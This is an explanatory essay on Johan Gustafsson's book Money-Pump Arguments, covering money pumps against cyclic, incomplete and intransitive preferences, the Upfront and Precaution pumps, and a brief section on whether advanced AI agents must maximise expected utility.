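# Johan Gustafsson's Money-Pump Arguments and its defence of the axioms of expected utility

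## Money pumps, foresight and cyclic preferences

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free. Decision theorists use money pumps to test preferences. If a pattern of preferences would lead a clear-headed person to hand over money for nothing, it looks irrational. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In their example, a job candidate prefers contract A (full professor, $5,000) to B (associate professor, $5,500), B to C (assistant professor, $6,000), and C to A. A dean who knows this can charge the candidate to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A.

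*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan E. Gustafsson, uses arguments of this kind to defend the whole of Expected Utility Theory, the standard theory of rational preference under risk. The theory concerns prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. According to the theory, there is a function u that assigns a number (a utility) to each final outcome, such that the agent finds prospect X at least as preferable as prospect Y exactly when

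Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in X, and the sums run over all final outcomes. The agent ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility.

Gustafsson restricts expected utility theory to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, where four axioms together entail it. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds X at least as preferable as Y, and Y at least as preferable as Z, also finds X at least as preferable as Z. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z. Continuity excludes infinitely large gaps in value. It requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also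 prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y if the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble if that chance is low enough.

The order of Gustafsson's arguments matters because each relies on the earlier ones. His argument for Completeness uses none of the other axioms, his argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, and so on to Continuity, for which he says he has only something close to a money-pump argument. Before defending any of the axioms, he discusses cyclic preferences, the most familiar target of money-pump arguments, and introduces most of the methods he uses in the rest of the book.

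### The standard pump

An agent is choosing among three cups of coffee. Cup A has one lump of sugar, B has two, and C has three. The agent cannot taste the difference between A and B or between B and C, and they prefer less sugar when they taste no difference. They can taste the difference between A and C, and they prefer C because they have a sweet tooth. So they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

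An ordinary person can easily form cyclic preferences by comparing things two at a time and on more than one dimension. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) collects several examples, including one from George Schumm about boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each of three boxes holds a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer can distinguish shades of a colour only when they differ enough. The shades can be such that the buyer prefers the first box to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time because one colour looks better and the other two look the same.

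Suppose the coffee drinker starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, and the drinker accepts both trades. Finally, the exploiter offers A back for a small fee. Let A− be A minus the fee. A− is a souring of A, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If the fee is small enough, the drinker still prefers A− to B, and so pays. The drinker now has the original cup and less money.

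An agent who falls for this is choosing myopically, treating each offer as if it were the only one. Making a plan may not help. A "naive" planner considers all the available options and chooses one, say B, without asking whether they would stick to the plan. They make two trades to get B, but when they are then offered A−, they take it because they prefer it to B.

### Seeing the pump coming

The exploiter must not know anything about the scheme that the agent does not, because losing money to somebody better informed is no sign of irrationality. But once the agent knows the full series of offers, the standard money pump stops working. Frederic Schick made this point in 1986, writing that the agent "need not act as if he wore blinders".

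Backward induction makes the reply exact. The agent predicts their last choice, uses that prediction to settle the choice before it, and so on back to the start. At the third offer, they would trade B for A−, which they prefer. At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave them with C. Since they prefer C to A, they presumably also prefer C to A−, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with C, and refusing it means ending with A. So they accept the first trade, which is free, refuse the second, and end with a cup they prefer to the one they started with.

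Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that such an agent escapes, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that they do not escape. It adds a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. In the last of the three rounds, the agent accepts whatever is on offer, because they always prefer it to what they hold and nothing comes after it.

In the second-to-last round, an agent who accepted the first offer holds C. If they swap it for B, they will end with A− in the last round. If they refuse, they will get the same offer again, accept it and end with B. They prefer A− to B, so they swap. An agent who refused the first offer still holds A. Taking C would lead to B, while refusing again would lead to C, and they prefer B. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent therefore accepts every offer and pays to get A back. Refusing an offer only leaves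 them one step behind in the cycle, and they always prefer the next step. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

The reasoning assumes that the agent would be rational, and would still trust their own later rationality, even at points in the tree that can be reached only by an irrational choice. That trust is questionable, because an agent who has just chosen irrationally has some evidence that they are prone to do so.

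Gustafsson shows how much depends on this. Suppose the agent expects that if they accepted the first offer, they would foolishly refuse all the later ones and end with C. Refusing the first offer leads to B, as before, and they prefer B to C, so accepting is irrational. The foolishness they predict would then occur only after an irrational choice, which is where one might expect it. These expectations are consistent, and the agent keeps their money. Rabinowicz had anticipated the worry in general terms and thought that, in short problems, a confident agent could treat a past deviation as an isolated mistake. Perhaps they could, but that gives no reason to think rationality requires such confidence.

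### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A, and the exploiter announces the following:

1. Pay a small fee to keep A, with no further offers (this gives A−), or refuse and go on to offer 2.
2. Swap A for B, with no further offers, or refuse and go on to offer 3.
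3. Swap A for C, or refuse and keep A.

At offer 3 the agent would take C, since they prefer it to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between A− and B, and they prefer A−, so they pay at the first offer to keep a cup of coffee they already had.

This decision problem is BI-terminating, which means that every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the problem. A proof can therefore use the much weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and trusts their own rationality, at points they can reach without having made an irrational choice. It needs no assumption about what they would do or believe after an irrational choice.

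The proof works by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse offer 1. Then the agent arrives at offer 2 still rational and still trusting themselves. Suppose it is rational to refuse offer 2 as well. Then they would also be rational at offer 3, where they would take C, and they would foresee this at offer 2. But refusing offer 2 would then give them C when they could have had B, which they prefer. So refusing offer 2 is irrational, and an agent who had reached that offer rationally would take B. They can foresee that at offer 1 too. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B, when paying would have given them A−, which they prefer. This contradicts the supposition that refusing offer 1 is rational, so rationality requires the agent to pay.

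Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying can consistently be rational, because an agent who expects to take B if they refuse has a reason to pay for A instead. They are responding to the objection that paying could be irrational too, which would leave the agent with no rational choice.

No parallel proof is available for the pump with repeated offers. There one can show that if refusing the first offer is rational, refusing leads to B. To get a contradiction, one would also have to show that accepting leads to A−. But an agent who accepts still has choices to make, and one cannot assume that the agent would make them rationally until one has shown that accepting is rational. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent has no choices left after paying.

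The design extends to longer cycles by adding more offers, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. If a one-cent price difference never changes the agent's preferences, the exploiter can repeat the cycle any number of times, and the opening offer can become A for a fee of $1,000,000.02. The same proof, repeated down the tree, requires the agent to accept. Rabinowicz had maintained in 2001 that no BI-terminating exploitation scheme of this kind existed, a claim corrected by the 2020 paper, which he co-wrote.

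Tom Dougherty's "deluxe" pump was another earlier attempt to do without backward induction. The agent starts with a unit each of A, B and C and faces three separate trades, each of which they prefer to accept whatever they do about the others. The pump works only if the goods come in units and the agent's taste for another unit does not depend on how many they have. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that accepting one trade might affect how rationally the agent handles the next, in which case the dominance reasoning fails.

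Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, restates Schick's objection and the Upfront Money Pump using only one-syllable words, so money pumps become "wealth pumps". He names Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as recent writers whom the argument had not reached.

The Upfront Money Pump, however, works only against people who look ahead. A myopic agent would refuse to pay for A, refuse B because they prefer A to it, and accept C, all without paying anything. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" appeared in *Mind* in April 2025. "Sophisticated" is the usual word for agents who use backward induction, and the title suggests that one pump works against all three types. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reprints the drawing he devised for it, an impossible stairway on which A appears higher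 than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

A money pump against a different target also avoids assuming that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue against people who, for instance, prefer a treatment with a known 50% chance of success to either of two untested ones, even though they know that exactly one of the untested treatments would work.

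### What the argument assumes

The argument needs several premises to get from the fact that the agent pays to the conclusion that their preferences are irrational. The central one is the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem they face and has exactly one available plan for walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, which would leave them with X. If another available plan would leave them with a souring of X, which they like less than X, then it is irrational to follow that other plan. A plan is "available" if the agent can intentionally follow it from their current position in the decision problem.

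According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational in every situation if there is some possible situation in which they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson defends this by denying that there is rational luck: whether somebody is rational should not depend on whether an exploiter happens to come by. On this view, the money-pump argument applies to ordinary life even though few people will ever meet an exploiter.

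Decision-Tree Separability is the principle that the rational status of an option depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Advocates of resolute choice deny this, because they think agents should stick to a plan they have adopted.

To justify the fee, Gustafsson assumes that when a rational agent prefers X to Y, they still prefer some souring of X to Y. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by refusing on principle to pay for anything. The assumption looks doubtful for someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, since even the smallest fee might be too large. Gustafsson would then replace the certain loss of a coin with a small probability of losing one. The exploiter would profit only some of the time but still risk no loss.

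The pump must also be possible, which Gustafsson concedes is a substantial assumption. His hardest case comes from population ethics, where many people have cyclic preferences over populations of different sizes. On one metaphysical view, a person could have come into existence only through their actual causal history. If so, no series of offers could lead to the same people by different routes, and nobody could run the pump on those preferences. Gustafsson rejects this view. He argues that nobody thinks a person could die in only one way, and he sees no reason to treat beginnings differently from ends.

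The premise most open to doubt may be the one linking exploitation to irrationality, and Rabinowicz doubted it in the same paper in which he first showed that foresight is not enough. He compares cyclic preferences with a lack of trust in one's future beliefs. A person who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to base their present probabilities on their future ones. Such a person seems perfectly reasonable, yet a persistent bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since an agent with cyclic preferences expects no such decline, and then considers a married couple with shared assets. If the spouses' preferences differ, an exploiter can trade with each in turn and pump the household, though neither spouse has done anything irrational.

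Gustafsson answers the example of the couple in his reply to a similar point by Brian Hedden. Spouses get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the agent in the money pumps wants the same things at every stage and knows at each stage what they did before, so no conflict of aims excuses the loss. That seems right about the couple. It is a weaker reply to Rabinowicz's other thought, that preferences might be well grounded in the qualities of the options and still be costly. The 2020 paper leaves the question open.

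### Reasonable first choices and self-regulation

J. Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak have each defended versions of the objection that there is nothing wrong with the payment itself. When the agent pays for A in the Upfront Money Pump, they cannot get A for free, because they cannot make their later self turn down C. Paying is the best they can do, given what they will choose later.

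Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is reasonable given the preferences. He and Katie Steele reply that the argument is aimed at the preferences, not at that choice. The agent will not keep A for free, and this is only because their own preference for C would lead them to trade A away at the last offer. This is a good reply, but it relies on judging the agent by whole plans as well as by single choices. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in the tree is available, meaning that the agent *could* intentionally carry it out. A critic who counts a plan as available only if the agent *would* carry it out will not think that keeping A for free was ever an option.

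Arif Ahmed, in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), defends the cyclic agent in another way, and Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had suggested something similar in 2001. Ahmed's self-regulating agent considers the prospects of all the available plans and asks which they would pick in a direct choice among them. They then avoid, where they can, any option that might rationally lead to a prospect they would not have picked. With cyclic preferences it is not obvious how to pick from a large menu, since for every item the agent prefers some other. But the agent would not pick A−, because they prefer A both to A− and to every prospect they like less than A−. They therefore refuse to pay at offer 1, and get B.

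Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent as well. The agent knows that refusing leads to B and prefers A− to B, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed answers that such agents still keep their money. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the question is whether they are rational. Ahmed also suggests that an agent should judge even the predicted results of their present options by what they would pick from the full menu. Gustafsson objects that this assumes what is in dispute, but the same objection could be made to his proof. Its last step assumes that an agent faced with A− or B should follow their preference between those two, and a self-regulating agent refuses to do so when A is also on the menu.

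A pump that works even on self-regulating agents would avoid this stand-off, and John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump seems to be one. The agent first chooses among three branches, which offer A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A respectively. On every branch, the agent takes the soured option, though another branch offered the unsoured version for free. But as Ahmed pointed out, the pump fails as an exploitation scheme. Someone who starts with A may end with C−, which they prefer to A, and the exploiter has to give up C to get the fee.

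Gustafsson's own version uses chance. Three events are equally likely, and a second minus sign marks a further small cost. The agent starts with the gamble G.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| G− | A− | B− | C− |
| G* | C−− | A−− | B−− |

The exploiter first offers to swap G for G−. If the agent accepts, there are no further offers. If the agent refuses, chance decides which event occurs, and the exploiter then offers C−− for A, A−− for B, or B−− for C. The agent would accept any of these swaps, since each is a step up the cycle, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing G*. The agent prefers G− to G* because it gives the same three cups with the same probabilities, only less soured. Self-regulation cannot help, because the agent prefers G to both gambles they can expect to end up with and has no better option to hold out for. They therefore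 accept G−, although they could have kept G by refusing every swap.

This pump also requires the premise that if two gambles have the same probabilities and every outcome of one is a soured version of an outcome of the other, the other should be preferred. Gustafsson uses it to rank G− above G* by matching outcomes across equally likely events, comparing the A− of event 1 with the A−− of event 2, and so on. Someone with cyclic preferences might instead compare the gambles event by event. On that method G* beats even G, because whichever event occurs, G* gives them something they prefer to what G gives. Gustafsson notes this himself and uses it to support his case, since an agent who accepted both methods would have to prefer G to G* and G* to G. An agent who keeps the cyclic preferences must therefore reject one of the methods, and can escape this pump only by rejecting the one that matches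 outcomes across events.

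## Incomplete preferences and the argument for Completeness

The agents in these pumps pay because they prefer one option to another at every offer. An agent with no preference between two options is harder to exploit, since no preference gives them a reason to trade. Completeness, the first of the four axioms, requires such an agent to be indifferent, which means finding each option at least as preferable as the other. An agent who finds neither at least as preferable as the other has a preferential gap and violates Completeness.

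Gustafsson uses the example of an apple and an orange whose qualities are so different that the agent cannot compare them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a more serious case, in which somebody has to choose between caring for their mother and fighting for their country. In an example by Robert Aumann, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There may be a range of probabilities at which they cannot compare the cocoa with the lottery, rather than an exact probability at which they are indifferent.

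### Telling a gap from indifference

An indifferent agent and an agent with a gap can behave alike in a single choice between the apple and the orange. Replacing every indifference with a gap in preferences that satisfy Expected Utility Theory would not make them any easier to exploit. The distinction therefore has to make some practical difference, and Gustafsson finds one in how the two agents respond to small losses. An agent who is indifferent between two identical free apples will prefer the free one as soon as the other costs a cent. An agent who cannot compare the apple with the orange may still be unable to compare them when the apple costs $1, even though they prefer a free apple to a $1 apple.

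Gustafsson stipulates that there is a preferential gap between two prospects only if at least one of them has a souring that leaves the gap in place. There might be prospects that an agent cannot compare until one of them gets worse by any amount. He treats those as cases of indifference, because his later argument for Transitivity mainly needs from indifference that any souring breaks it.

He also makes the substantive assumption that if a small charge on the apple leaves the gap in place, some small charge on the orange does too. His reason is that a gap reflects perplexity about the comparison, and perplexity that persists despite a loss on one side should also persist despite a loss on the other. This seems safe on one common view of gaps, where the agent is torn between several complete rankings, some with the apple on top and some with the orange. A ranking that favours the orange does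 so by some margin, so a small enough charge on the orange will not reverse that ranking, and the rankings will still disagree.

A harder case is someone who cannot compare existing with never having existed, because never existing has no soured (slightly worse) version. Gustafsson sets this case aside by restricting the theory to outcomes an agent could face in some decision problem.

### A pump that only permits exploitation

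Ruth Chang described a simple pump for gaps in 1997. The agent has an apple and knows that two offers are coming. They can first swap the apple for an orange, and if they do, they can then swap the orange for the apple less $1. They have a gap between the orange and the apple less $1, so neither choice at the second offer is irrational. This means they cannot use backward induction to predict which they will make. At the first offer, they do not prefer the apple to the orange, so it may seem that swapping is not irrational either. An agent who makes both swaps ends up with the apple they could have kept, but has $1 less.

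But the agent may just as well stop at the orange, and then the exploiter has only exchanged an orange for an apple. In 2010, Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza distinguished forcing from non-forcing money pumps. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to accept every step. Chang's pump is non-forcing because the agent can avoid the loss without acting against any preference. The exploiter therefore has only a chance of free money.

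Still, an agent who makes both swaps violates the Principle of Unexploitability. Gustafsson identifies what has gone wrong and uses that diagnosis to build a forcing money pump.

### Why the first swap is the mistake

Gustafsson rejects the use of forward induction to show that the second swap is irrational. In this reasoning, the agent assumes that their first choice was rational. It would not have been rational to give up the apple only to buy it back, so they conclude that they must now keep the orange. Gustafsson replies that the free apple is gone by the second offer, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. He relies here on Decision-Tree Separability, by which only the options still available matter. These are the orange and the $1 apple, and the agent prefers neither to the other.

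Gustafsson therefore argues that the first swap is irrational, using three further premises. The first is John Broome's Irrationality of Single Sourings. Suppose an agent could have X, but knowingly goes on to a choice between Y and a souring of X, which they like less than X. If they then take the souring, their sequence of choices is irrational. According to the second premise, the Principle of Rational Decomposition, if a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. According to the third, the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, the rationality of a choice may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what they will in fact do.

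Now suppose that an agent with rational beliefs and preferences swaps the apple for the orange. If they then bought the apple back, their beliefs and preferences at the two offers would be the same as they actually are, because a different choice does not change what came before it. The two swaps together would be irrational, so at least one of them would be irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second would not be, so the first would be. Whether the first swap is irrational cannot depend on what follows it, so giving up the apple is irrational even if the agent then keeps the orange.

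The general result is Minimal Unidimensional Precaution: it is irrational to give up X for a later choice between a souring of X and some Y, unless one prefers Y to the souring. In 2016 Gustafsson held that the first swap was irrational only if the agent went on to make the second. He has since rejected that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

Another, more direct argument for precaution is that giving up the apple cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to it, and may lead to something they like less.

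Rational Decomposition may be the most doubtful of the new premises. Gustafsson defends it by pointing out that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If every choice was acceptable when the agent made it, a ban on the sequence never guided the agent.

Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in 2012. Suppose the agent is torn between two rankings. One puts the orange above both the free apple and the $1 apple, and the other puts it below both. The first ranking supports taking the orange and the second supports buying the apple back, so each swap seems acceptable. But both rankings put the free apple above the $1 apple, so making both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson replies that this agent is choosing myopically. Rabinowicz then amended the example so that the agent is wrongly confident that they will keep the orange. Gustafsson answers that the ban on making both swaps still gives the agent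 no guidance at any moment. This reply seems weak. If the agent's prediction was reasonable, they lost a dollar because it turned out false, and people can lose money that way without making any irrational choice.

### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent who takes precautions keeps the apple and escapes Chang's pump. Peter Hammond had described another pump in which precautions don't help, because whatever the agent does first, they reach a point where it is not irrational to pay for something they could have had for free. But that pump is also non-forcing, since the agent may still choose not to pay.

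Gustafsson's own pump turns precaution against the agent. With the fruit and sums of money filled in, the agent again starts with the apple, and the exploiter announces the following:

1. Pay $1 to keep the apple, with no further offers, or refuse and go on to offer 2.
2. Pay $2 to keep the apple, with no further offers, or refuse and go on to offer 3.
3. Swap the apple for the orange, with no further offers, or refuse and go on to offer 4.
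4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay $1, or refuse and keep the apple for free.

Suppose the agent's gap between the fruits remains when the apple costs up to $2 or the orange up to $1. At offer 4, they might take either the free apple or the $1 orange. At offer 3, they can take the orange for free or go on to a choice between the $1 orange and an apple they do not prefer to the free orange. Precaution requires them to take the free orange.

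Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the $2 apple and the orange. The agent has a gap between these as well, and might take either. At offer 1, they can have the apple for $1 or go on to offer 2, where they might end up with the $2 apple or with the orange, which they do not prefer to the $2 apple. Precaution requires them to pay the $1. They could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer.

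The free apple is still one of the tree's final outcomes, but precaution at offer 3 stops the agent from reaching it. So at offer 1 they compare the $1 apple only with the $2 apple and the orange, not with the apple they already have.

This decision problem is not BI-terminating, because backward induction allows the agent to refuse offer 2. Gustafsson nevertheless gives a proof that does not assume anything about how the agent would behave after an irrational choice. It has three stages:

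- Suppose the agent can reach offer 4 without an irrational choice. Then they might take either option there, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse offer 3. That contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose instead that they can reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. By the first stage, refusing offer 3 must be irrational, so they would take the orange. At offer 2 they might then choose either way, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse offer 1. This is another contradiction.
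- Suppose, finally, that they can reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. By the second stage, refusing offer 2 must be irrational, so they would pay $2 for the apple. But they could have paid $1 at offer 1, so refusing offer 1 was irrational, which is again a contradiction.

The agent therefore cannot rationally refuse offer 1. If small differences in money don't close the gaps in their preferences, the exploiter can repeat the scheme to make the opening payment large, as with the Upfront Money Pump.

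### Remembering what one turned down

Precaution makes sense when somebody else will make the later choice, but in this pump the agent will make it, and they do not have to take the $1 orange at offer 4. They can refuse every offer and keep the apple without ever acting against a preference.

They can do this systematically by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. For example, an agent who has refused the $1 apple will not then pay $2 for it, and one who has refused the free orange will not then pay $1 for an orange. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent who follows this policy can refuse the first offer and end with either the orange or the apple, having paid nothing.

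The policy never requires agents to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming, and they can predict their own choices. Suppose it did require this of an agent who had turned down X. The policy now rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, which leaves only Z, and the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Everything they could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, and with foresight they would have taken X.

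Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves general results about a rule of this kind. At each point, the agent drops any currently acceptable plan that was worse than a plan available earlier. An agent who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds even if the agent's preferences are not transitive, as long as they contain no loop in which each prospect is at least as preferable as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next.

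The results cover agents who use backward induction, and also naive planners, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. Looking ahead is not enough without remembering earlier options. Rabinowicz had proposed that when options tie in backward induction, the agent should work out the problem separately for each tied option and then pick the solution they like best. Petersen shows that agents with incomplete preferences can still lose out if they use this method without the additional rule.

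Petersen also proves that, in cases without uncertainty, no forcing pump works on agents with such preferences, even if they are myopic. This appears to contradict Gustafsson because the two use "forcing" differently. Petersen calls a pump forcing if the agent's own preferences compel them to take the loss, whereas in the Precaution Money Pump, precaution compels them. The disagreement is therefore about whether rationality requires precaution.

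### The Conservative Approach

An agent who lets options they turned down earlier affect their choice violates Decision-Tree Separability, because those options are no longer available. Gustafsson considers a closely related idea, the Conservative Approach to resolute choice, on which agents follow the plan they have adopted unless they prefer to deviate from it. This is milder than other forms of resolute choice because it never requires them to act against their preferences.

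The Conservative Approach, however, blocks the derivation of precaution only if it is a requirement of rationality. If it were just one acceptable way to break a tie, taking the $1 apple in Chang's pump would not be irrational either, and the fault would still lie with the first swap. A defender must therefore say that an agent who planned to keep the orange is irrational when they buy the apple back, even though they do not prefer the orange. Gustafsson's objection to forward induction applies here too, since the free apple is no longer available when the agent decides. Mark Machina tried to answer the charge that such reasoning honours sunk costs. According to Gustafsson, Machina showed only that earlier choices can affect the utility of present options, not that options the agent never took can do so.

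The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket acts against their preference for leaving. An agent who keeps the orange because they once had a free apple does not act against any preference, and they have to settle the choice somehow. This makes the policy sensible, but it does not show that settling the choice differently would be irrational.

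If the agent in Chang's pump is certain that they will break the tie by keeping the orange, giving up the apple seems harmless. Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about the agent's expectations, so its premises are no less plausible when the agent is certain. But Rabinowicz's amended example concerns an agent who is highly confident of keeping the orange, and Rational Decomposition looks less plausible in that case.

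### What rationality requires and what agents will do

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Some writers on AI safety have instead made a prediction, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility because otherwise they would pursue strategies that are worse than others available to them. But an artificial agent with incomplete preferences could avoid losses by following the policy of remembering what it turned down. It would then have no practical reason to complete its preferences, even if Gustafsson is right that incomplete preferences are irrational.

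John Wentworth once described an agent that will not trade between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza in either direction, and saw nothing inherently wrong with it. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Petersen replied to them in defence of Elliott Thornley's proposal, which relies on preferential gaps to create AI systems that willingly shut down.

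One reply is that an agent who follows the policy comes to behave as if their preferences were complete, because each refusal limits what they will choose later. After turning down the free orange, for example, they will reliably take the free apple over the $1 orange, and an observer who saw only that choice could not tell whether they preferred the apple.

Petersen answers with a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule could go either way at the start, but once it begins walking, anybody can predict where it will end up. The answer is less straightforward for agents who do not know what choices might come up. For them, Petersen proves that the policy does not complete the agent's preferences at all if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one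 another permanently limits how far the policy can complete the preferences.

The rejoinder also does not show that the agent satisfies Completeness as Gustafsson understands it in the book. He suggests there that having a preference between two prospects means being disposed to form a psychologically real ranking of them on comparing them. (He published another argument for the axiom, "A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness", in *Theory and Decision* in 2025.)

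Gustafsson introduces this definition to answer the worry that Completeness would require people to hold an opinion about every possible pair of options. An agent needs only a procedure for ranking two prospects when they compare them, just as a calculator works out sums on request without storing them all in advance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book gave an early statement of the theory, likewise required only that people can tell which they prefer, if either, of any two alternatives put before them. Requiring only a procedure makes Completeness feasible for a limited mind, but it does not help somebody who has compared the apple with the orange and still cannot rank them.

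## Transitivity, Independence and Continuity

An agent with complete preferences can violate Transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth now cares only about taste, and so is indifferent between cups that taste the same. Let A now be the cup with three lumps, B the cup with one and C the cup with two. The drinker prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C, and between C and A. The only other way to violate Transitivity with complete preferences and no strict cycle is to prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between C and A.

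The Upfront Money Pump fails against both agents. Its last offer is a swap of A for C, and an agent who is indifferent between the two may keep A.

### Turning indifference into a cycle

In *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*, Gustafsson (2010) set out to pump these agents too. An obvious method is to break the indifferences with small bonuses or charges. Suppose the cup with three lumps costs two cents, the cup with two costs one cent, and the cup with one is free. The drinker still prefers the two-cent cup to the free one. If any price difference breaks an indifference, they also prefer the free cup to the one-cent cup, and the one-cent cup to the two-cent cup. These preferences are cyclic, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them.

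But this begs the question against anyone who finds a standard counterexample to Transitivity convincing. Somebody might be indifferent between a trip to Florida and a trip to California, and still be indifferent if the Florida trip came with a small bonus, even though they prefer Florida with the bonus to Florida without it.

George Schumm's example of boxes of Christmas ornaments suggests a method that needs no bonus, because each comparison between boxes depends on a different colour. The method requires three sets of options with the same intransitive pattern, one for each colour, and the coffee drinker may have only one such set.

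Gustafsson uses a single set three times, by making the cup depend on which of three events occurs:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | B | C |
| L2 | B | C | A |
| L3 | C | A | B |

Exactly one of the events will occur, the agent gives each some probability, and the choice of lottery does not affect which one occurs. In event 1, L1 gives the drinker something they prefer to what L2 gives, and in the other two events it gives something they like equally. By a dominance principle, they should therefore prefer L1 to L2. The same principle implies that they should prefer L2 to L3, because of event 3, and L3 to L1, because of event 2. These preferences form a strict cycle, and the construction also works for the other intransitive pattern. The traveller who is unmoved by a small bonus has no reason to reject the dominance principle, so this argument does not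 beg the question against them.

### Mongin's two objections

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, doubted that suitable lotteries always exist, though he did not dispute the dominance principle. His milder objection is that the probabilities depend on the agent's beliefs, which a theorist cannot dictate. If the agent is certain that event 2 will not occur, they have no reason to prefer L3 to L1, which breaks the cycle. Using a roulette wheel does not solve this problem, because the agent may not believe what they are told about the wheel.

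This objection seems weak. The argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent pays, so the exploiter can look for three events that the agent considers possible. Only somebody certain about almost everything would have no such three events. The preferences that remain once the cycle is broken also still look intransitive, although Mongin describes them as a well-behaved ordering. The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, yet in both events they consider possible, they are indifferent between what L1 and L3 give them.

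His deeper objection is that preferences can depend on the event. A rock climber does not know whether they will be in excellent, fair or mediocre condition next year. In excellent condition, they would find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull, and in mediocre condition, equally horrendous. They would prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only in fair condition, when they would be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the other two. If the three events are the three conditions, the lotteries produce only one strict preference and no cycle. Mongin argues that using a roulette wheel instead does not help, because each colour is compatible with all three conditions, so the climber has no definite preferences given a colour.

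The exploiter seems to have an answer in both cases. If the climber's preferences are intransitive only when they know they are in fair condition, the exploiter can wait until then. If the preferences are intransitive while the climber is unsure of their condition, the exploiter can use the wheel to award those uncertain climbs, and the colour that comes up should not change the climber's preferences, since it has nothing to do with fitness. Gustafsson's version of the dominance principle allows this, because A, B and C can themselves be uncertain prospects.

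However, that form of the principle requires agents to compare gambles event by event even when each event leaves them with a further gamble. This is close to what Independence requires, and Gustafsson concedes that the principle may seem to assume part of what he later sets out to prove.

### The book's other route

The book therefore also defends the method of small charges. Gustafsson now has an answer to the traveller example, in which he uses Austin and Boston as the destinations. If the traveller stays indifferent despite a $1 charge, the indifference behaves just like a preferential gap. The exploiter can then use the Precaution Money Pump, with indifference in place of the gap.

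This reply adds no new commitments for a reader who accepted the argument for Completeness. A reader who rejected precaution in that argument can reject it here too, and is left with the dominance argument.

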